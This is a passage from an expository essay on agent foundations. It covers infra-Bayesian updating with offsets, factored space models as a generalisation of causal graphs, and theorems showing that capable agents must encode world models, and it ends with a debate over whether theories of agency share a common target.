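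In advance, A is worth 1/3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. B is worth 2/3 whatever k is, so the agent prefers B. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for A and 0 for B, so the agent switches to A, even though its original plan already allowed for this news.

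Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. The agent keeps the probabilities 1/3 for red and k for black without rescaling them. It then adds a fixed amount, called the offset, which is the probability of yellow times the payoff for yellow, or 2/3 − k here. After the update:

- A is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − k), which is 1/3 in the worst case;
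- B is worth k + (2/3 − k), which is always 2/3.

These are the values from before the draw, so the agent sticks to its plan.

The offset lets the theory represent beliefs that no credal set can. Suppose yellow pays ½ under both tickets. The offset is then ½(2/3 − k), and a bet that pays r for red and s for black has a worst-case value equal to the smaller of r/3 + 1/3 and r/3 + 2s/3. A bet that pays 1 for both colours is worth 2/3, so we multiply all values by 3/2 to make that value 1. A bet that pays ½ for both colours is then worth 3/4. Under any set of probability distributions, a bet that pays ½ for certain is worth ½, so no credal set can represent this belief.

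Credal sets are therefore a special case of infradistributions, and nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* also describes them this way. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published the same update rule in 1993. They stated it in terms of an agent's preferences between actions, without offsets or the duality.

Recent work uses credal sets more than offsets. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses ordinary credal sets to represent the beliefs of an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies the same kind of problem and measures the learner against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses offsets in a finite setting, and describes them as what distinguishes its method from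 applying credal sets directly.

### Translating between kinds of hypothesis

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses come in four types. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's behavior as an input, while a third-person hypothesis describes the whole world from outside. Either can be static, covering all of time at once, or dynamic, describing one step at a time.

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | for each policy, a belief about the agent's whole sequence of actions and observations | a belief about the starting state, and a rule that takes a state and an action to the next observation and state |
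| Third-person | a belief about the whole history of the world | a belief about the starting state, and a rule that takes each state to the next |

A policy here is a complete plan of what to do after any sequence of observations. Kosoy and Appel's theory has a translation between each pair of neighbours in the table, and they looked for conditions under which every route from one cell to another gives the same result. They proved this for three classes of hypothesis, which differ in what a state contains:

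- Acausal: a state contains the agent's policy and everything that will happen. The environment can respond to the policy itself, for example by predicting it.
- Pseudocausal: a state contains everything that will happen, but not the policy.
- Causal: a state is a rule that gives the next observation after any actions the agent takes.

All the routes agree if we start from a first-person static hypothesis of any of these classes. If we start from a third-person one, they agree only if translating it into first-person form and back returns the original.

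To see what can go wrong, suppose an agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.1. To turn a third-person belief into a first-person one, the agent updates on its own action. Any probability that the belief gave to other actions becomes an offset and is assigned a value of 1, the best possible. This value is used because a worst-case calculation ignores the best possible value.

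Suppose the third-person belief contains two distributions, one in which the agent certainly goes left and one in which it certainly goes right. When we update on "right", the first distribution gives 1 and the second gives 0.1, so the worst case is 0.1, which is correct. Updating on "left" likewise gives the correct value, 0.4. But suppose the belief is a single distribution in which the agent goes left with probability 0.999. Updating on "right" then gives 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999, or 0.9991, and updating on "left" gives only 0.4006. The agent would therefore go right, because the belief assigned that action such a low probability. The condition excludes such beliefs by requiring the third-person belief to state what would follow from each policy and leave the choice of policy completely open.

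These theorems cover less than the table might suggest. In the acausal and pseudocausal classes, each state contains the entire future, so the dynamic rule only reads off the next item. Kosoy and Appel chose these states because they are just rich enough to express every hypothesis in each class, but left open when a hypothesis about ordinary physical states, which contain no record of the agent's future, can be put into first-person form.

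They also studied translations between classes. A pseudocausal hypothesis becomes a causal one without loss if we add a state that counts as the best possible outcome and send the agent there whenever it does something its predicted history rules out. Going from acausal to pseudocausal can lose a great deal, as in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, and that she values living and paying at 0.4, living without paying at 0.5, and dying at 0. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

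In the pseudocausal version, the states no longer record her policy, so in the worst case the driver treats someone who would pay as someone who wouldn't. She then dies with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 she reaches town and pays, which contradicts the prediction and is assigned a value of 1. The value of paying therefore falls from 0.396 to 0.01.

When beliefs are sets of probability distributions, there is an exact condition for avoiding such losses. If the hypothesis allows a distribution μ for one policy, then the chance that a second policy would contradict a history drawn from μ must be at least x times the distance from μ to the nearest distribution that the hypothesis allows for the second policy. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the condition holds for all policies, the translation preserves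 every policy's value as long as no outcome is worth more than x.

For the hitchhiker, the chance of a contradiction is 0.01 and the distance is 0.99, so x can be at most 1/99, which is far less than her outcomes are worth. The translation is safe when a predictor's serious mistakes are likely to be discovered, but in the desert the victim usually dies before that can happen.

### Causal graphs and the problem of copies

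Factored space models also generalise something older, in this case the use of causal graphs to work out which variables depend on which. A causal graph joins variables by arrows from causes to effects, and a rule called d-separation lets us read off which variables are independent. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A variable along the path blocks it if we know that variable's value, unless the arrows on both sides point into the variable. In that case it blocks the path if we know neither its value nor the value of anything it affects. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked.

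Rain and a sprinkler can both make grass wet. In a causal diagram, their arrows meet at the grass, so rain and the sprinkler are independent until we learn whether the grass is wet. If we know it's wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

A distribution fits the graph if it is the product of the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The classical theorem about d-separation is that two variables are d-separated given a third exactly when they are independent given that third variable in every distribution that fits the graph.

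The rule runs into trouble when one variable is a function of another. Let X be a fair coin flip, Y an exact copy of X, and Z a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. Once we know Y, X gives no more information about Z. Once we know X, Y gives no more information about Z either. We can show that no graph of the three variables expresses both facts:

1. X and Z are independent given Y, so no arrow can join them directly, because nothing can block a path that has no variables in between.
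2. Y and Z are independent given X, so no arrow can join them either.
3. Z is therefore on its own in the graph, which makes it independent of X and Y. But Z agrees with X 90% of the time.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of this argument, in which Y is the average of many variables. It is meant to cover cases like the temperature of a gas, which is a function of the energies of its particles. The same problem arises for any graph that includes both the temperature and the particles.

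### Structural independence

A factored space model starts from a set of possible outcomes instead of a graph. Each outcome is a combination of one value from each of several factors, which represent independent sources of randomness. Here the two factors are the coin and the error, each with the values 0 and 1, giving four outcomes. X and Y both equal the coin. Z equals the coin if the error is 0, and the opposite if the error is 1. All three variables are functions on the four outcomes, so a copy needs no special treatment.

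The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. When we already know something, the possible outcomes form a smaller set C, and a history given C must meet two conditions. Its factors must determine the variable within C, and C must contain every combination of a setting of those factors that is possible in C with a setting of the remaining factors that is possible in C.

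The second condition matters if we learn that Z is 0. The possible outcomes are then coin 0 with no error and coin 1 with an error, so the coin now carries information about the error. The history of X given Z = 0 must include both factors.

| Variable | History | History given Y = 0 | History given Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | coin | none | coin, error |
| Y | coin | none | coin, error |
| Z | coin, error | error | none |

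The histories of X and Z do not overlap given Y = 0 or given Y = 1, so X and Z are structurally independent given Y. Since X and Y are the same function, Y and Z are also structurally independent given X. Without conditioning, the histories of X and Z overlap at the coin, so X and Z are not structurally independent. No graph could express these facts together.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every distribution that factorises over the space, meaning every distribution in which the factors are independent. One direction takes only a short calculation. Let A and B be events whose histories given C have no factor in common, and split the factors into two groups, J, which is the history of A given C, and the rest, K. Within C, A restricts only the factors in J, and B restricts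 only those in K. Write a for the probability that the factors in J take values allowed by both A and C, and c for the probability that they take values allowed by C. Let b and d be the corresponding probabilities for K, with B in place of A. The factors are independent, so

- P(A and C) = a × d
- P(B and C) = c × b
- P(A and B and C) = a × b
- P(C) = c × d

The product of the first two equals the product of the last two, so A and B are, by definition, independent given C.

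The other direction is harder. The main idea is to change the distribution of one factor at a time and see which changes can affect the probability of A given C. These factors are exactly those in the history, so if A and B shared one, some distribution would make them dependent. Checking only the distributions close to a given one is enough, because independence is a polynomial equation in the factors' probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere.

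The phrase "every distribution" excludes coincidences. If we flip two fair coins, the first coin is statistically independent of whether the two match. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, they match with probability 0.51 when the first is heads and 0.49 when it is tails. Whether they match depends on the first coin's factor, so it is not structurally independent of that coin.

### From graphs to factored spaces

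Any causal graph of variables with finitely many values can be turned into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, and the grass gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. The graph has one arrow, from rain to grass, and the factored space has three factors:

- whether it rains;
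- whether the grass would get wet if it rained;
- whether the grass would get wet if it didn't.

The first factor determines whether the value of "wet" comes from the second or the third. The probability of wet grass is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, as in the graph. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this construction gives a one-to-one correspondence between the distributions that fit the graph and those that factorise over the space. Two variables in the graph are d-separated given a third exactly when they are structurally independent given that third variable in the space.

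The order of causes carries over too. The history of "rain" contains one factor, and the history of "wet" contains all three. In general, one variable is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when its history is a proper subset of the other's. Garrabrant and colleagues call this relation structural time. It also applies to variables that don't appear in the graph, such as the sum of two that do.

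The copied coin rules out a translation back that keeps all the independences, so causal graphs are a special case of factored space models in the same sense that credal sets are a special case of infradistributions. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the classical theorem about d-separation follows from theirs. This requires the match between d-separation and structural independence, but their printed proof of the match assumes the classical theorem. Their claim therefore depends on a direct proof of the match, which they say is also possible.

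People also use causal graphs to predict the effects of interventions, such as turning the sprinkler on by hand. These theorems don't cover that use, since they concern independence and order in time. A distribution also doesn't determine its factored space. We could model any data with a single factor that contains everything, but then no two variables that really vary would be independent. So researchers still have to find the right factors, just as they have to find the right graph.

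### Joining the two frameworks

Garrabrant and colleagues cite no infra-Bayesian work, although factored spaces and infra-Bayesianism both involve sets of probability distributions. An infradistribution can be a convex set of distributions, and a factored space determines the set of distributions under which its factors are independent. The simplest way to connect them would be to treat a factored space as an infra-Bayesian belief that the true distribution is in that set.

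This fails because the set is not convex. Suppose the factors are two coins. If both are certain to land heads, they are independent, because there is nothing left to learn about either. The same is true if both are certain to land tails. But in an equal mixture of these two distributions, seeing one coin tells us how the other landed. The duality requires us to include all mixtures, which gives every possible distribution on the two coins.

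The worst-case values show the same thing. Every outcome is certain under some distribution in which the coins are independent, so the worst-case value of a bet is its lowest payoff. An agent that knew nothing about the coins would assign each bet that same value. A theorem joining the two frameworks would therefore have to represent the factors by something other than the set of distributions they allow.

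## Whether theories of agency have one target to agree on

Theorems connect natural latents to condensation, and connect infra-Bayesianism and factored space models to older mathematics. In each case, the formalisms already had something in common. People in agent foundations disagree about whether theories of agency all describe the same thing, and whether we should expect many more such links depends partly on the answer.

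It helps to separate three kinds of agreement:

- Two formalisms agree when there is a translation between them, as there is between the lambda calculus and Turing machines.
- Two AI systems agree when they have learned the same concepts, so that we could work out what one represents from what the other represents.
- Researchers agree when they hold the same opinion.

Any of these can occur without the others. Heisenberg, for example, used Schrödinger's integrals while rejecting his picture of the atom.

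### The case for a simple core

In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named one side of the dispute. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define in a short formula, or more like the evolutionary fitness of an organism, a useful idea that depends on many details of the organism and its surroundings. Realists expect it to be more like momentum, but Ngo was sceptical.

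Realists can point to expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, and Leonard Savage in 1954, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Realists can also argue from selection. Evolution, markets and the training of neural networks all favour whatever performs well, so if good performance requires a particular internal structure, unrelated systems will end up sharing it. Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems.

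The best-developed selection theorems concern world models, meaning knowledge of the environment that could be used to predict what an action will do. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt in 1970 with the good regulator theorem, whose slogan was that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted that fixed response as a model, even though it could be the same action in every state.

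### Long-term goals require a model

Richens and colleagues set out to prove what the slogan had promised. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions, and the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ depends only on s and a, and never changes;
- the agent can see which state it is in, and does not choose at random;
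- someone can give the agent goals made of up to n steps in order, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences;
- for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The conclusion is that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every P. If n is more than 1, the error is at most

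√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, for example, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it with probability 0.3. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can move left, then push the door ten times and succeed at most r times, or it can move right, then push the door ten times and succeed more than r times. When r is 2, the chance of at most r successes is 0.38, so an optimal agent moves right. When r is 3, the chance is 0.65, so it moves left. From this switch, we can infer that the median number of successes in ten attempts is 3, so the probability of opening the door is roughly 0.3. An agent that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, making the estimate less accurate.

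The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, with the same n and δ, the permitted error is about 0.005, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen. There is no bound for one-step goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is perfect at these goals may reveal nothing about the size of any P. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, whether that action works nine times in ten or one time in five.

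They also tested the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Savage's theorem lets us assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent, but the beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that we could even assign them to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem, by contrast, recovers the true probabilities. If we instead judge the agent's success by its own model of the world, the same proof recovers that model, though this assumes that the agent has one.

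### Adapting to change requires a causal model

An earlier theorem, in Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), starts from a different ability, that of choosing the best policy after the environment changes. It covers agents that make a single decision, such as a prediction, that does not affect their environment. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. For almost all such tasks, the agent's best policies after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of these interventions, determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others.

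Suppose an agent wins a prize if it correctly predicts whether there will be a storm, and the probability of a storm is 0.8. If someone prevents the storm with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, the probability of a storm becomes 0.8 × (1 − q). The best prediction changes from "storm" to "no storm" when this falls to 0.5, at q = 0.375. If we didn't know the original probability, we could calculate it from the switching point as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

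We can then repeat the test while someone holds the needle of a barometer at "low". If the agent still switches at 0.375, the barometer does not cause storms, even if the two are closely correlated. Weather records alone could not establish this, because the same correlations fit a causal arrow in either direction.

Richens and Everitt also proved that the theorem holds approximately. If the policies fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. They proved a converse too, that anyone with an approximate causal model can find policies that come close to the best after any such intervention. Within this class of tasks, being able to adapt and having enough information for a causal model are nearly equivalent. This is closer to the two-way results of the 1930s than a proof that ability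 implies knowledge would be on its own.

### What the agent must know depends on the task

The two theorems recover different things. As Richens and colleagues explain, an agent can pursue goals perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing which of two variables causes the other at a given moment. It needs to know only how the pair will change after each action. An agent that must cope with someone altering one of the variables does need to know which causes which.

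*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence its main point. Its theorems require good performance only on average over a set of bets, and they allow the agent to choose at random. If one bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, choosing the worse one lowers the success rate by three quarters, so an agent that falls only 3% short of the best possible rate on average can choose it at most 4% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the same agent could choose the worse bet about three quarters of the time. The agent therefore has to learn the differences that matter to the bets, and Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

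Nayebi proves that an agent that sees only part of the state needs a memory that separates histories with different futures. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a related case, in which the agent observes only its own history and any knowledge of the world must be in its memory.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the 2025 theorem to agents that may choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best success rate, but its choices reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, the paper gives simpler bets. With the sticky door, we can ask the agent to bet either on one success or on a run of s failures. When P is 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.34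 and four have probability 0.24, so a perfect agent bets on the failures when s is 3 and on the success when s is 4. These two choices alone show that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

His theorem for partly observed environments applies even to an agent that can't distinguish any state from any other, an odd consequence that he points out himself. The goals refer to the true states, so the best such agent wanders at random until it happens to have pushed the door often enough, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. Its only intelligent act is its first move, which shows which bet it prefers. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the environment in this way.

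| What the agent does well | What its behaviour must reveal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-step goals | nothing about the size of any probability | Richens and colleagues |
| Long sequences of goals, with the state in view | approximate probabilities of each action's effects | Richens and colleagues |
| Long sequences of goals stated in hidden states | the same probabilities | Cifuentes |
| Single decisions after any local change | a causal graph and its probabilities | Richens and Everitt |
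| Bets on future observations, with the state hidden | a memory that separates histories with different futures | Nayebi |

Real agents may also know some parts of their environment and not others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an imperfect agent responds only to its goal and the current state, no single δ below 1 can hold for goals of every length. This is unsurprising, since an agent without memory can't count its attempts. Their more useful result concerns one probability at a time, and requires the agent to do well only on goals that depend on that probability. If n is 10, δ is 0.05 and P is 0.3, it guarantees an error of at most 0.06, compared with 0.22 from the 2025 theorem. However, their procedure checks its result against the true probability, which must therefore already be known.

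These theorems support the argument from selection but also limit it. Capable agents that face the same tasks will share some knowledge. The theorems establish that this knowledge is present in an agent's choices but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorems also do not determine how the agent forms concepts or what it wants.

### Agreement between AI systems

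Nayebi also announces that, under assumptions that rule out superfluous internal distinctions, any two agents whose losses shrink to zero on the same tasks must divide their histories in the same way, apart from labelling. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob also concerns the concepts of two agents, whereas Gillen and Chiang's theorems concern two formalisms for describing concepts.

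There is also evidence from neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. But current networks learn largely from photographs, text and code that people made, which could also explain why their representations are similar. Such networks would resemble each other even if very different minds did not.

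Even if networks agreed completely, two theories of concepts would not necessarily be equivalent. Both might predict the agreement for different reasons, and one of them might fail for systems that nobody has built yet. A proof that the two theories are equivalent would not show whether any network satisfies their assumptions.

### Several things called agents

One argument against a common target is that "agency" may have no single definition. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) recommend not looking for a canonical one. They describe agents by seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing the world, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning, learning and acting independently. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room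 both rank low on these scales. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to be an agent.

Theories of agency mostly concentrate on one or two of these capacities. Infra-Bayesianism is mainly about belief and decision, while natural latents and condensation are about how an agent divides up the world. Theories of different capacities can both be right without being equivalent, as theories of digestion and vision can. Even theories that use the same term may be about different things. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

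The capacities do work together, which is some reason to expect a theory of the whole. Chai and Railton call them a connected "functional kind". But Kleene could test the lambda calculus on agreed examples, and there is no comparable procedure for showing that a theory of agency has failed to capture a proposed example of an agent, such as a human being or a vacuum cleaner.

The transition probabilities in the 2025 theorem are a partial exception. They are facts about the environment that don't depend on anyone's theory of agents, so theories of what agents know have a target to agree on. Researchers have no similar list of correct answers for what an ideal agent with limited computing power should believe or which concepts it should use.

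### Arguments from precedent

Altair's comparison with the theory of computation treats the 1930s as a model for agent foundations. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a blog post that its author describes as incoherent and under revision, uses the same precedent more sceptically. It separates four levels at which we can define computation:

1. what a Turing machine can produce;
2. how computable problems divide into classes of difficulty;
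3. what is feasible in our universe;
4. what chips, neurons or other physical systems do.

The equivalence between Turing machines and the lambda calculus holds at the top level and doesn't depend on the other levels. The post asks at which level, if any, a theory of agency could exist, and proposes testing this by how different a universe could be before the theory stopped working.

Kant tried to list every possible concept of God and show that none had enough content to prove that God exists. Someone might similarly try to list the levels at which we could define agency and show that none has enough content for the theorems researchers want. If the attempt failed, the gap in the list might suggest a new direction. The world-model theorems already show that one fairly abstract level has some content, because they hold in any environment of the right form, whatever its physics. But what they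 prove depends on the agent's goals, whereas the set of Turing-computable functions doesn't depend on any such choice.

*We are confused about agency* criticises the common phrase in its title. Its author is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description, and thinks agency is more like biological life. Living things share general principles, such as evolution, but use many different mechanisms. On this view, expected utility works well for ideal agents, but researchers may need different theories for different aspects of limited agents.

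A commenter replied that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time in the same way. The commenter believes that the anomalies in expected utility theory point to a better theory, and that any theory of limited agents should reduce to the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. The author answered that this tells us something about a clean theory of limited agents if one exists, but doesn't show that one does.

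The author's logic is right, and the history of computation adds a further difficulty. BSS machines restricted to whole numbers compute exactly the recursive functions, but the BSS model and computable analysis differ on which functions of real numbers are computable. Similarly, two theories of limited agents could both reduce to expected utility for unlimited agents and still differ on every agent that anyone could build.

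The comparison with biology supports the author less than it first appears to. Another commenter pointed out that a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks by which genes regulate each other, and so still lacked basic concepts. Agency might likewise have important general principles that nobody has found, even if no single theory covers everything. The same commenter thinks the core of a theory of minds would be whatever a mind keeps when it is free to change itself. The author suspects a system could improve itself with very little theory, as machine learning systems seem to be starting to do.

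The two came closer on a practical point. The author accepts that researchers lack the concepts needed to align AI, but would rather study specific problems, such as how people could read what a system knows or how a system could reliably accept correction. This agreement is one of opinion, and it might lead the researchers further apart mathematically, since separate problems can call for separate formalisms.

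The Kantian post quotes a suggestion that would test this question on a smaller scale. Researchers use "coherence" for several properties of an agent, including how well a single utility function explains its behaviour and how far the agent avoids undermining itself. The suggestion is to list these properties, then work out which are equivalent, which tend to occur together and which are independent.
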